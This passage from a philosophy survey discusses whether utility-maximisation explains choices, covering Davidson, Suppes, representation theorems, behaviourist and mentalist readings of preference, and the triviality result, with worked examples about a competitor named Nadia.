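The experiment also counts against treating consistency as a precondition for having preferences. Davidson and Carlsmith could identify cycles in the subjects' preferences in the early sessions. These cycles later disappeared, but they might have persisted, so their disappearance was a discovery about these subjects.

### Suppes's statistical laws

Suppes agrees that psychology can't be reduced to physics, but he thinks Davidson exaggerates the difference between them. Measuring preferences may disturb them, but measurement also disturbs systems in quantum mechanics. Modern physics studies systems that are open to outside influence, and most of its fundamental laws are statistical. Suppes says that neither psychology nor physics meets Davidson's standard for a fundamental theory.

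Davidson called the statistical laws of physics "serious" because physical theory itself fixes sharp probabilities, and he thought generalisations about reasons could never fix such probabilities. Suppes offers a counterexample, a model of how children learn simple mathematical concepts.

In the model, a child either has learned a concept or hasn't. A child who hasn't learned it answers correctly with probability p, by guessing. On each trial, such a child has a probability c of learning the concept, and after that always answers correctly. If every child starts out without the concept, the probability of a correct answer on trial n is

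1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose there are two possible answers, so p is 0.5, and c is 0.2. The model then predicts that 50% of answers will be correct on the first trial, 60% on the second, 68% on the third and about 93% on the tenth. It also gives the chance that a child's last mistake comes on any given trial. With these numbers, one child in six should never make a mistake.

The averages alone don't show whether children learn suddenly. The average curve would be exactly the same if every child's probability of answering correctly rose gradually, by a fifth of the remaining distance to 1 on each trial. But a child's answers before the last mistake should improve if learning is gradual, and look like guesses throughout if it is sudden. So the sudden-learning model makes predictions beyond the curve a researcher might use to fit it, without describing anything in the brain.

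Davidson could reply that this is a law about answering questions, not about beliefs and desires. Suppes anticipates this objection and answers that the children were learning concepts that became part of their beliefs about the world. No display appeared twice, so they couldn't succeed by attaching a fixed response to each picture. His answer seems right, although the model includes very little about what the children want, which a theory of choice would need to include. The model also doesn't link beliefs to physical states, so it is compatible with Davidson's denial of strict laws between them. But it does show that psychology can have precise statistical laws without such links.

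Suppes also rejects Davidson's claim that we can't properly test decision theory without a theory of what people mean by their words. The man who takes the apple may be choosing red things or things on the left, but ruling out such alternatives is a standard problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. Researchers have studied animals' preferences for different foods and sugar solutions without using words. This answer works well for apples and sugar water, but it is less convincing for preferences about things an experimenter can hardly present without words, such as inheritance tax.

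### Whether explanations must assume rationality

If transitivity is part of what it means to have preferences, it is open to Salmon's complaint about Hempel's law, that nothing could count against it. Lee argues that Davidson didn't always treat transitivity this way. In 1957 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that if their predictions failed, they would have to reject the combination of the formal model and its empirical interpretation, and revise one or the other. They treated rationality as an idealisation, much as Hempel did when he compared rational agents to an ideal gas.

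Lee finds the same approach in the sociologist Max Weber. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, Weber suggested first working out what people would have done if they had stayed calm, then attributing the difference between that and what they did to their emotions. He compared the assumption of rationality to that of a perfect vacuum. The assumption can be useful even if traders are not usually calm.

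According to Lee, later research showed that the particular assumptions of the 1957 model were false. Kahneman and Tversky found that people reverse their preferences when the wording changes, as in the disease problem. People also ask for more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and experimenters can use this to induce cycles. The 1957 model would have hidden some of these results, because Davidson and Suppes would have counted someone who chose differently between two logically identical pairs of gambles as indifferent. Kahneman and Tversky could recognise a reversal because they assumed that people believed the probabilities stated in the question, and so didn't need Ramsey's method.

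This history supports Lee's reading over Davidson's later one, because psychologists found evidence against the axioms but still described their subjects as having preferences. In the 1980s Davidson tried to accommodate irrationality by dividing the mind into parts, each fairly consistent. Lee considers this somewhat ad hoc, and points out that Davidson didn't use it to explain the laboratory results.

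Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, goes further and argues that explaining an action never requires us to present the agent as rational. In one of his examples, experimenters showed people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, and asked which they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turned over only the A. They should also have turned over the 3, since an A on its back would break the rule. We can explain this by supposing that people reason forwards from "it has an A" but not backwards from "its number is odd". This explanation works even though it attributes bad reasoning to them.

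Another example comes from villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed was similar within a village but differed by up to 30% between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. The best explanation seems to be that mothers copied their neighbours, even though they could have seen that more children survived elsewhere.

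Grüne-Yanoff replaces the rationality requirement with an intelligibility requirement. The explanation must state a general rule that leads from the agent's attitudes to the action, and the rule must not allow just any conclusion. "She does what her neighbours do" qualifies, because it rules out most of what she might have done. He adds that some theories systematically connect intransitive preferences with choices, so even cyclic preferences can explain what people do.

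If this is right, coherence matters for explanation because it is one pattern that choices might follow. An agent with cyclic preferences can also follow a pattern, and a researcher who knows that pattern may predict the agent's next choice better than one who fits a utility function.

### Rosenberg's argument about measurement

Davidson thought the study of reasons was different from physics but not worse. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argues that it is worse, at least as a way of predicting behaviour. In *Economics: Mathematical Politics or Science of Diminishing Returns?* (1992), he argues that economists have not become much better at prediction, despite becoming much better at mathematics, because they rely on beliefs and desires.

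To better predict what somebody will do, we need better measurements of what they believe and want. But Hempel saw that we can test a claim about someone's beliefs only together with a claim about their goals, and vice versa. Rosenberg argues that this stops the theory from improving. When a prediction fails, we have no independent way to tell whether we misjudged the person's beliefs or their goals, so we can't learn from the failure how to correct the principle that people do what they think will get them what they want.

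Asking people doesn't avoid this circularity. The lunch guest's answer to "Do you like pears?" is another action, and it is evidence of his tastes only if he understood the question and wanted to answer truthfully.

Measurement in physics can be circular too, because a mercury thermometer measures temperature only if mercury expands when it gets warmer. But physicists can compare it with a gas or electrical thermometer, and their theory of heat explains why all three work and where each goes wrong. Rosenberg thinks nothing similar will happen for belief and desire, because these categories don't match the kinds of state that brain science will discover. He therefore expects that no theory of the brain will correct our estimates of what people want.

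Rosenberg may well be right about everyday explanations, in which people invent a new desire whenever someone surprises them. Ramsey's method is harder to dismiss because, although it measures probabilities and utilities from choices alone and assumes that people maximise expected utility, its measurements can come out inconsistent. If the person who valued $4 halfway between nothing and $11 gives it a different value when the researcher measures it with another event, something in the theory is wrong. Rosenberg can still say that the method doesn't identify which part of the theory is wrong.

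The history of decision research also counts against his pessimism. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give too much weight to small probabilities. It accounts for choices that expected utility theory gets wrong, including the reversal in the disease problem. It still explains choices by how people value outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are, and it didn't depend on any discovery about the brain. But to predict a new choice with prospect theory, a researcher has to know which reference point people will adopt, and often has to guess it from the wording.

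Some mental quantities have fairly exact links to physical ones. Davidson describes the work of Gustav Fechner, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the felt intensity of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical intensity. This rule is approximately correct for loudness. People can also tune a note to the midpoint between two others, and their answers agree well enough to give a scale of pitch. Davidson accepts these as scientific results. His argument, like Rosenberg's, concerns states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.

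Davidson gives a further reason why such states are hard to identify from the brain. Two patches of red skin can be exactly alike even though only one is sunburn, because only one was caused by the sun. He thinks beliefs are similar, since what a thought is about depends partly on how the person came to have it. If so, a perfect scan of someone's brain wouldn't always show what they were thinking about, and a realisation principle might have to mention the person's history as well.

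### One role, many mechanisms

Many philosophers reply that a good explanation doesn't need an exact link to physics. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that quite different physical states can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Fodor's example in *Special Sciences* (1974) is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid for things with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. These have almost nothing physical in common, so no neat law of physics corresponds to a law about payments. Gresham's law can still be true and explanatory without one.

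Two people's liking for apples might likewise depend on different cells, and one person's liking might depend on different cells ten years later. The explanation "he took the apple because he prefers apples" could still be correct in every case. On this view, Rosenberg is right that belief and desire don't match the categories of brain science, but wrong to think this makes them useless.

Kim objected that multiple realisation can also weaken a generalisation. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested were jadeite, the results would give little reason to expect the same of nephrite. By the same reasoning, if people and octopuses produce choices in very different ways, experiments on people give little evidence about whether octopuses maximise expected utility. Even if the two choose alike under familiar conditions, they may choose differently under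 others.

How serious this is depends on why the mechanisms behave alike. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks show the same time because their makers adjusted them to, and either is reliable on land. On a rolling ship, only the quartz clock keeps good time. We have to know something about the mechanisms to know when they will stop behaving alike.

### Causes without strict laws

Later philosophers of science have found Davidson's assumption that every cause falls under a strict law the easiest part of his argument to give up. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, objects that Davidson's account of causation doesn't fit scientific practice. For Davidson, one event simply causes another, and the properties we mention belong only to our descriptions. But medical researchers who know that an event in someone's stomach caused an ulcer also want to know why *Helicobacter pylori* bacteria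 can cause ulcers in an acid environment, so they care which properties of the cause make a difference.

According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), one variable causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second, provided that the change doesn't affect the second by some other route. A generalisation that correctly describes what would happen under a range of such changes can explain an outcome, even if it fails outside that range and nobody knows the mechanism.

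By this standard, the lunch guest's belief that pears drip helps explain his choice if he would have taken the pear after learning it was a dry variety. His wish for a clean shirt helps explain it if he would have taken the pear while wearing an apron. We can test both claims without a brain scanner, and they can be true even if no strict law connects beliefs with brain states.

Sometimes the less detailed description even gives the better explanation. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. Saying it pecked because the triangle was scarlet is misleading, because it would also have pecked at a crimson one. Similarly, a complete description of the guest's brain might include many details that could have been different without changing his choice, so "He wanted to keep his shirt clean" may be the better explanation.

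This answers the charge that reasons can't be causes unless laws link them to mechanisms, but it doesn't show that every cause involving a desire is a reason. In an example of Davidson's, which Stueber also discusses, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip and the man falls. His desire caused him to let go, and without it he would have held on. But he didn't let go for that reason, because he didn't do it intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out, using only belief, desire and cause, what it takes for a reason to cause an action in the right way.

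More detailed questions about what would have happened can at least separate the two cases. Suppose the climber had believed that he could get rid of the weight only by cutting the rope. A climber acting on his desire would have reached for his knife, while the nervous climber's hands would have slipped anyway. An explanation by reasons implies that the action would change to suit the agent's beliefs, and an observer can sometimes check this without knowing how the agent works inside.

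Such tests are hard to carry out because it is difficult to change one belief and nothing else. Telling the guest that the pear is a dry variety may also make him think that the waiter wants him to take it, and he may take it out of politeness. This is the holism that Davidson described. Experimenters can vary who gives the information and how, and see whether the effect remains.

We also need to say what raising the guest's utility for pears would involve before we can ask what he would choose if it went up. For a behaviourist, raising it above his utility for apples just means that he now chooses pears. A mentalist takes it to mean strengthening his desire for pears, which affects what he chooses, how far he will walk for a pear and how disappointed he is when they run out.

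## What representation theorems prove, and what utilities stand for

Behaviourists and mentalists appeal to the same theorems, which prove less than either side might hope. Behaviourists point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern built utilities from preferences alone. Mentalists reply that numbers which fit so many choices probably measure something.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A lottery p gives each outcome z a probability p(z), and these probabilities add up to 1. For any number k from 0 to 1, the mixture kp + (1 − k)q is the lottery that gives each outcome z the probability kp(z) + (1 − k)q(z). The notation p ≽ q means that the agent ranks p at least as high as q, and p ≻ q means that it prefers p to q.

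In exact terms, the four coherence axioms are, for all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then there are numbers k and l strictly between 0 and 1 such that kp + (1 − k)r ≻ q and q ≻ lp + (1 − l)r.
- Independence: for every k above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if kp + (1 − k)r ≽ kq + (1 − k)r.

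Continuity is the least familiar of these. Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, explains it as the idea that an agent will trade anything off against anything else if the probabilities are right. An agent violates continuity if no amount of money would make it accept even the tiniest risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

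p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z).

Each sum runs over all the outcomes and gives the expected utility of a lottery. The function is unique up to a positive linear change of scale, which means that another function u′ also works if and only if u′ = au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

The theorem's notation also treats a lottery as just a list of final probabilities. A 50% chance of winning a ticket that has a 70% chance of a prize is therefore the same lottery as a 35% chance of the prize, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws.

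### From two observations to two predictions

Suppose Nadia has entered a competition. She would rather win a week in Rome than a weekend in Brighton, and would rather win either than win nothing. We can choose the two ends of the utility scale freely, so we assign 1 to the week in Rome and 0 to winning nothing.

To find Brighton's utility, we offer Nadia a choice between the weekend there for certain and a gamble on Rome. She takes Brighton when the gamble has a 60% chance of Rome, takes the gamble when the chance is 80%, and is indifferent at 70%. The gamble's expected utility at 70% is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so Brighton also has a utility of 0.7.

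This commits her to choices we haven't observed. Suppose we offer her Brighton for certain or a ticket with a 50% chance of Rome, 30% chance of Brighton and 20% chance of nothing. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71, and Brighton's is 0.7, so she should take the ticket.

Or suppose we offer her a choice between a 70% chance of Brighton and a 50% chance of Rome, with nothing otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.49 and 0.5, so she should choose the chance of Rome. We can also derive this without mentioning utility. Nadia is indifferent between Brighton and a 70% chance of Rome, so by independence a 70% chance of Brighton is as good to her as a 49% chance of Rome. A 50% chance of Rome is better than that, because it replaces a 1% chance of nothing with a 1% chance of Rome, and she prefers Rome to nothing.

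| Nadia's choice | Status |
|---|---|
| Rome over Brighton, and Brighton over nothing | Input |
| Indifferent between Brighton and a 70% chance of Rome | Input |
| The mixed ticket over Brighton for certain | Predicted |
| A 50% chance of Rome over a 70% chance of Brighton | Predicted |

The predictions could easily fail. Many people like certainty, and might choose Brighton when it is guaranteed but Rome when both options are risky. No utility for Brighton fits both choices, because Nadia would need one above 5/7 to choose Brighton over the mixed ticket and one below 5/7 to choose the 50% chance of Rome. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox. Kahneman and Tversky found that people consistently choose this way, as Meacham and Weisberg (2010) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

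So Nadia's fitted utilities do more than redescribe her choices, but only because we assumed the axioms. The theorem guarantees that we can summarise her preferences with numbers if she satisfies the axioms, but it gives us no reason to think she does.

The choice of scale doesn't affect the predictions. If we multiply the utilities by 100 and add 20, we get 120 for Rome, 90 for Brighton and 20 for nothing. Brighton's utility is now 75% of Rome's instead of 70%, so that ratio has no meaning. On either scale, though, Brighton lies 70% of the way from nothing to Rome. If we square the original utilities instead, we get 1, 0.49 and 0, which keep the prizes in the right order but wrongly imply that Nadia would have taken the gamble with a 60% chance of Rome.

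### What Savage adds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent already has probabilities. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts. An act, such as "£10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't", gives a consequence for each possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it can be represented as a ranking by expected utility. The probability function in this representation is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

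His most important axiom resembles independence. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are.

We can then work out Nadia's beliefs from her bets, much as in Ramsey's method. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry, she gives rain a probability of one half.

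This works only if £10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Suppose she walks to work when it is dry but needs a taxi when it rains, so money is worth twice as much to her on wet days. If she is still indifferent between the bets, then 2p = 1 − p, where p is the probability she gives to rain, and p is one third. So we can explain the same betting behaviour by attributing either of two different beliefs about the weather to her.

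*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a paper on when two such descriptions amount to the same thing, proves this for the general case. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* starts with an agent who maximises expected utility with probabilities p and utilities u. Take any other probability function c that gives some probability to every state that p does. Now let the utility of a consequence x depend on the state s, as follows:

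v(x, s) = u(x) × p(s) / c(s).

In every state that p treats as possible, c(s) × v(x, s) equals p(s) × u(x). Each act therefore has the same total whether we use c and v or p and u, so the agent's preferences are also the same. If we lower Nadia's probability of rain from 1/2 to 1/3, we can keep her preferences unchanged by multiplying her utilities by 1.5 on wet days and by 0.75 on dry ones.

Savage ruled this out by requiring the desirability of a consequence not to depend on the state in which it occurs. Nadia's choices could show some violations, such as preferring an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella if it doesn't. But they can't show whether everything matters twice as much to her on wet days, because we can always offset that difference by assigning her different probabilities. Bradley thinks the requirement is often unnatural. A bus fare may be a trivial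 expense in most states but unaffordable after a medical emergency.

Savage's theorem uses only Nadia's choices between acts. If we asked her how likely she thinks rain is, we would be relying on other evidence.

### Degrees of belief that aren't probabilities

Even if utilities don't vary with the state, the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, drew attention to this. Suppose Savage's theorem gives an agent the probability function p. In Zynda's example, the agent's degree of belief in any event E is instead

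b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

The agent believes in an event that is certain to degree 10 and in one that is impossible to degree 1. For a fair coin, it believes "heads" to degree 5.5 and "tails" to degree 5.5. These add up to 11, but it believes "heads or tails" only to degree 10. If its degrees of belief were probabilities, the sum would have to equal its degree of belief in "heads or tails".

This agent doesn't maximise expected utility. For each event, it multiplies its degree of belief by the utility of what it would get, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results. Suppose a ticket on a fair coin gives it a prize with utility 4 on heads and one with utility 2 on tails. The ticket's expected utility is 3. The agent's degree of belief in each outcome is 5.5, so heads contributes 5.5 × 4 − 4 = 18 and tails contributes 5.5 × 2 − 2 = 9, for a total of 27. The total is always nine times the expected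 utility, so the agent ranks every act just as an expected utility maximiser would.

Similarly, we can assign Nadia utilities of 10 for Rome, about 5.01 for Brighton and 1 for nothing. Instead of averaging these numbers, we then raise each one to the power of its probability and multiply the results. A 70% chance of Rome comes to about 5.01, the same as Brighton, and every other lottery keeps its place in her ranking. The uniqueness result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when we average the utilities.

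*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares belief with length to argue that these are only changes of notation. We could measure length on a scale where laying two rods end to end means multiplying their numbers instead of adding them. We would have to rewrite the law relating a spring's stretch to the force on it, but springs would behave as before. Zynda's numbers likewise convert one by one into probabilities, and his agent's method of combining them changes to match.

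The same paper treats Nadia's two possible beliefs about rain as genuinely different. If she gives rain a probability of one half, she thinks it is as likely as dry weather, whereas if she gives it one third, she thinks it is less likely. No change of scale could turn one of these opinions into the other. This seems right, and it makes the problem with Savage's assumption more serious than the one in Zynda's example.

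Zynda himself proposed that only the order of an agent's degrees of belief is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then couldn't say that someone thinks one thing is much more likely than another. People would quickly choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in their confidence presumably helps to explain why one choice is quicker than the other.

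### Why the theorems don't establish psychology or norms

Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that we can't use representation theorems to find out what people believe and want. We can represent someone as having beliefs and desires they don't have, just as we can represent a cash machine as a bank clerk who never gets tired.

In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act, don't change. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to bring it about, but he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem therefore assigns him the same utilities as before, but those utilities no longer describe what he wants.

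The theorem doesn't rule out someone having Moriarty's desires and still acting like Holmes. That may be impossible, but showing so requires a further claim about how desires and actions are connected. Meacham and Weisberg consider several claims that might work.

Everyday behaviour counts against the claim that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe what they believe and want. Some people drive three miles further for cheaper petrol and spend more on the extra petrol they burn than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If we claim only that the numbers are roughly right, other theories, such as prospect theory, are more accurate at the same level of detail. If we restrict the claim to hypothetical agents who satisfy the axioms perfectly, we have no evidence about what those agents believe and want.

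We could instead define "utility" as whatever number the theorem produces. That definition can't be false, but it gives us no reason to think that utilities have anything to do with wanting. It also implies that people who violate the axioms have no utilities.

The theorems also don't prove that anyone ought to maximise expected utility. Even if we accept, perhaps because incoherent agents are exploitable, that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, someone can satisfy them without maximising their own expected utility. Suppose Jones most wants to drink a glass of whisky, and drinking it has the greatest expected utility for him, but he pours it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole fit those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, he has broken none of the axioms.

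To criticise Jones, we need to assume that the utilities in the theorem are his own, and that assumption failed for Holmes. If we make that assumption true by definition, Jones must have maximised his utility. We could make the weaker claim that people ought to act as if they were maximising expected utility, but this only means that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which we had already assumed.

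These arguments succeed against anyone who relies on the theorems alone, but they don't show that Nadia's 0.7 measures nothing. Meacham and Weisberg themselves think that belief and desire are for psychologists to investigate in the ordinary way. If the 0.7 also predicted how long Nadia would queue for a weekend in Brighton, we would have some evidence that it measures how much she wants one.

### As-if models and the behaviourist reading

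In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2023) separates two different theories that economists call "expected utility theory". In Daniel Bernoulli's theory, from 1738, the agent works out how much utility each outcome would give it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the agent has a ranking of lotteries and takes the highest-ranked one available. Theorists work out the utility function afterwards, and it plays no part in the decision.

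"Nadia chose the mixed ticket because it had more expected utility" could be a true causal explanation on Bernoulli's theory. But on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the ticket has more expected utility because she prefers it, so the explanation is backwards.

The utilities can differ too. Nadia might expect to enjoy Brighton half as much as Rome. If she dislikes risk, she might be indifferent between Brighton and a 70% chance of Rome. Bernoulli would then give Brighton 0.5, while von Neumann and Morgenstern would give it 0.7. She could satisfy all four axioms without maximising her average enjoyment.

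In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage held that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and that this could be correct whether or not anyone calculates. Economists call this as-if modelling. The modeller takes no position on what goes on in the agent's head, and may even consider the model's account of it a fiction.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, as Dietrich and List report. Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's remark that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. If so, saying that an option maximised someone's utility only repeats that they chose it.

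Behaviourists can still offer a more limited kind of explanation, by showing how one choice fits into a pattern. The economist Ian Little defended this approach in 1949, in a passage that Thoma (2021) quotes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Answering an imagined critic, he argued that a map drawn only from behaviour can explain behaviour, just as a map of England explains the terrain of England even though surveyors drew it only from the terrain.

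Nadia's utility function can show that a choice fits a larger pattern and how that pattern continues, but not what produced it, just as a map shows where a ridge runs but not how it formed. The function is also less well supported than a surveyor's map, because it covers many choices that nobody has seen her make, and we filled those in by assuming the axioms.

Guala's *Preferences* gives an example against treating preferences as choices. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have different preferences. A behaviourist can distinguish them by mentioning what Tony believes, but belief is the kind of mental notion behaviourists wanted to avoid.

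Dietrich and List add that a theory can be about much more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up broken pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if economists could observe only choices, their theories could still be about what people want. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to limit their evidence to choices, when they could also use what people say and how their bodies respond.

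### The mentalist reading

On the mentalist view, "it maximised utility" can explain a choice, because it means that the agent had certain beliefs and preferences and that these produced the choice. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role, not by particular brain processes, so they can agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to replace decision theory with neuroscience.

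A mentalist about preferences doesn't have to be one about utilities. Bradley holds that preferences can't explain choices if they are only dispositions to choose, but he thinks a utility function merely describes preferences in numbers. We have scientific reasons to think that beliefs and preferences cause things, but none to think that utilities do anything beyond what preferences already do. On his view, Nadia's preference for the mixed ticket might explain why she took it, while the figure of 0.71 only shows where the ticket comes in her ranking.

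Moscati objects that Dietrich and List conclude too easily that preferences are real, because they accept whatever our best theories posit. Some psychologists explain choices by simple rules of thumb, such as rejecting the option with the worst possible result, and their models don't include preferences. If both kinds of theory are respectable, we can't use this principle to decide whether people have preferences or just rules. Dietrich and List could answer that their acceptance is provisional and that further evidence will decide between the theories. That is reasonable, but then the support for the mentalist reading comes from the further evidence rather than from the principle.

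People probably don't go through the steps in any of these models either, although behavioural economists often present prospect theory as an account of how people really decide. Moscati points out that in its later version, the decision maker ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and adjusts the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each one. He thinks this is too demanding for people to do even unconsciously, and so are the models based on rules of thumb, so he considers them all as-if models.

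His own position, which he calls "as-if mentalism", lets economists keep using psychological terms without claiming that anything in the mind corresponds to them. This describes a lot of economic practice quite well, but it makes "she maximised utility" a weak explanation. A calculation that Nadia never made, consciously or unconsciously, can't have caused her to take the ticket. At best, it can help researchers find things that did influence her, such as the chance of ending up with nothing.

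In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers the mentalist reading when we use decision theory to describe what people do, but argues that we can't dispense with the behaviourist reading when we use it to say what they should do. Explaining a choice is a descriptive task, so on his view "she maximised utility" can explain a choice, provided we mean it in the mentalist sense.

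The normative half of this division has some appeal, because an adviser can point out that two of Nadia's preferences conflict, and she can then revise one. Telling her to maximise her utility wouldn't help her much, since she may not know her own utility for Brighton. Jones is a problem for this approach because his preferences don't conflict. If his utilities only summarise his preferences, and his preferences are just dispositions to act, the adviser has nothing to say to him about the whisky.

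### Thoma's case for behavioural preferences

Thoma criticizes the descriptive half. She agrees that we often want to explain people's choices by their reasons, but argues that the preferences in decision theory, even if we treat them as mental states, don't give us those reasons.

In her main example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain this: she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. If he builds a decision-theoretic model with only "coffee" and "tea" as outcomes, her choices look inconsistent, so he has to add the caffeine, the meeting, whether she is running late, whether the tea is any good, and so on. The model's preferences are then between very detailed outcomes, while the desires that explain her choices are general, such as wanting to stay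 calm.

Thoma thinks a detailed preference explains very little by itself. Suppose a child swaps a card with a picture of a mythical creature for another one. If we ask her why and she says she preferred it, we will think she is making fun of us. We want to know whether the new card wins games, completes a set or just looks nicer. We can't tell from her preference for that card, with all its features, which of them she chose it for and which she merely put up with.

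The flatmate's model can still be useful, because it may help him infer from a pattern that Thoma likes to stay calm before meetings. But he can find the same pattern in a record of her choices. If people act on their detailed mental preferences, their choices are as good a guide to their underlying general desires as those preferences are, and if they don't, the preferences don't explain what they did.

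She also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. Someone who makes coffee while half asleep probably thinks only about coffee. They would have chosen tea if they had had a meeting, and a behavioural model of their choices can be accurate even if they have never formed an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting when I'm not late". Behavioural preferences also let economists apply the same theory to rats and pigeons without taking a view on the animals' minds.

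So for Thoma, "she maximised utility" doesn't explain why she drank tea, although it may help somebody to find the explanation.

A mentalist could reply that some utility functions do assign numbers to general features. Bradley sets out a theorem about options that vary in several respects, such as taste, calm and convenience. Suppose the agent's preference between two options never depends on what they have in common. Then, if at least three respects matter and some technical conditions hold, an option's utility is the sum of separate utilities for each respect. If coffee gains 2 points for taste but loses 5 for calm on the day of a meeting, the model implies that "staying calm mattered more to her than the taste", which sounds like an ordinary explanation.

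This reply works only if the modeller picks the right features. Caffeine would be the wrong one, because whether Thoma minds it depends on whether she has a meeting. The flatmate would need to think of calm instead, and he probably would, because he already knows something about how she thinks. That supports Thoma's claim that the general desires are what explain her choices, but it also suggests that a utility model can include them.

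Moscati raises a different difficulty, which is that ignoring the psychology of choice has drawbacks as well as benefits. Thoma accepts that the psychology can be worth studying when people systematically violate the theory. The Allais paradox shows that they do so even in simple choices between lotteries.

### Preferences as dispositions

Guala thinks that a preference is a disposition to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs, rather than behaviour or a mental state. On the night Tony eats at Bella Napoli, he is still disposed to choose Vesuvio, so the disposition can't be the same thing as his choice. It also doesn't have to be mental, because quite different things can have the same disposition for different reasons.

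A committee can have cyclic preferences even when each member's ranking is transitive. Suppose three members rank a park, a library and a swimming pool. The first ranks them park, library, pool; the second library, pool, park; and the third pool, park, library. By majority vote, the committee prefers the park to the library, the library to the pool, and the pool to the park. A single person might have the same cycle because she notices cost when comparing one pair and noise when comparing another. The committee's cycle comes from its voting rule and hers comes from how she pays attention, so no psychological theory of one will explain the other.

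Guala compares preference with force in physics and fitness in biology. These are abstract notions that cover many different cases, and scientists need different theories to explain where particular forces come from. Similarly, he thinks choice theorists use preferences to explain choices, and psychologists explain why people have those preferences.

On this view, "he maximised utility" can explain a choice in the modest way that "the glass was brittle" explains why it broke. Saying that Tony maximised utility implies, for example, that he would have gone to Vesuvio if he had learned it was open.

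Dietrich and List could reply that they hold almost the same view. They too define preferences by their role and allow them to have many physical bases, so the disagreement may only be about whether to call a committee's preferences "mental". Guala accepts that the disagreement is partly about words. But he points out that philosophers developed this way of defining mental states so that they could study the mind without looking inside the brain. The economists who want more psychology in their models want to look at what lies behind people's choices, so it is misleading to call both groups mentalists.

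His own view is weak on prediction because knowing a disposition doesn't tell us when it will fail, as with the pendulum clock at sea. The person's cycle may disappear if somebody shows her a list of all the costs, but the committee's cycle may survive the same list because it comes from the voting rule.

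## Why some utility function fits any behaviour, and what restores content

We could predict Nadia's choices only because we treated a week in Rome as the same prize every time we offered it. If Rome on Monday and Rome on Tuesday count as different prizes, she can choose however she likes and still maximise some utility function. The same is true of every agent, so saying that an agent maximises utility has no content unless we limit which utility functions are allowed.

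### The triviality result

Let h* be the whole course of action that an agent in fact takes, from its first choice to its last. Define a utility function U over courses of action:

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

No course of action has a utility above 1, and the agent's own has a utility of exactly 1. So the agent maximises U.

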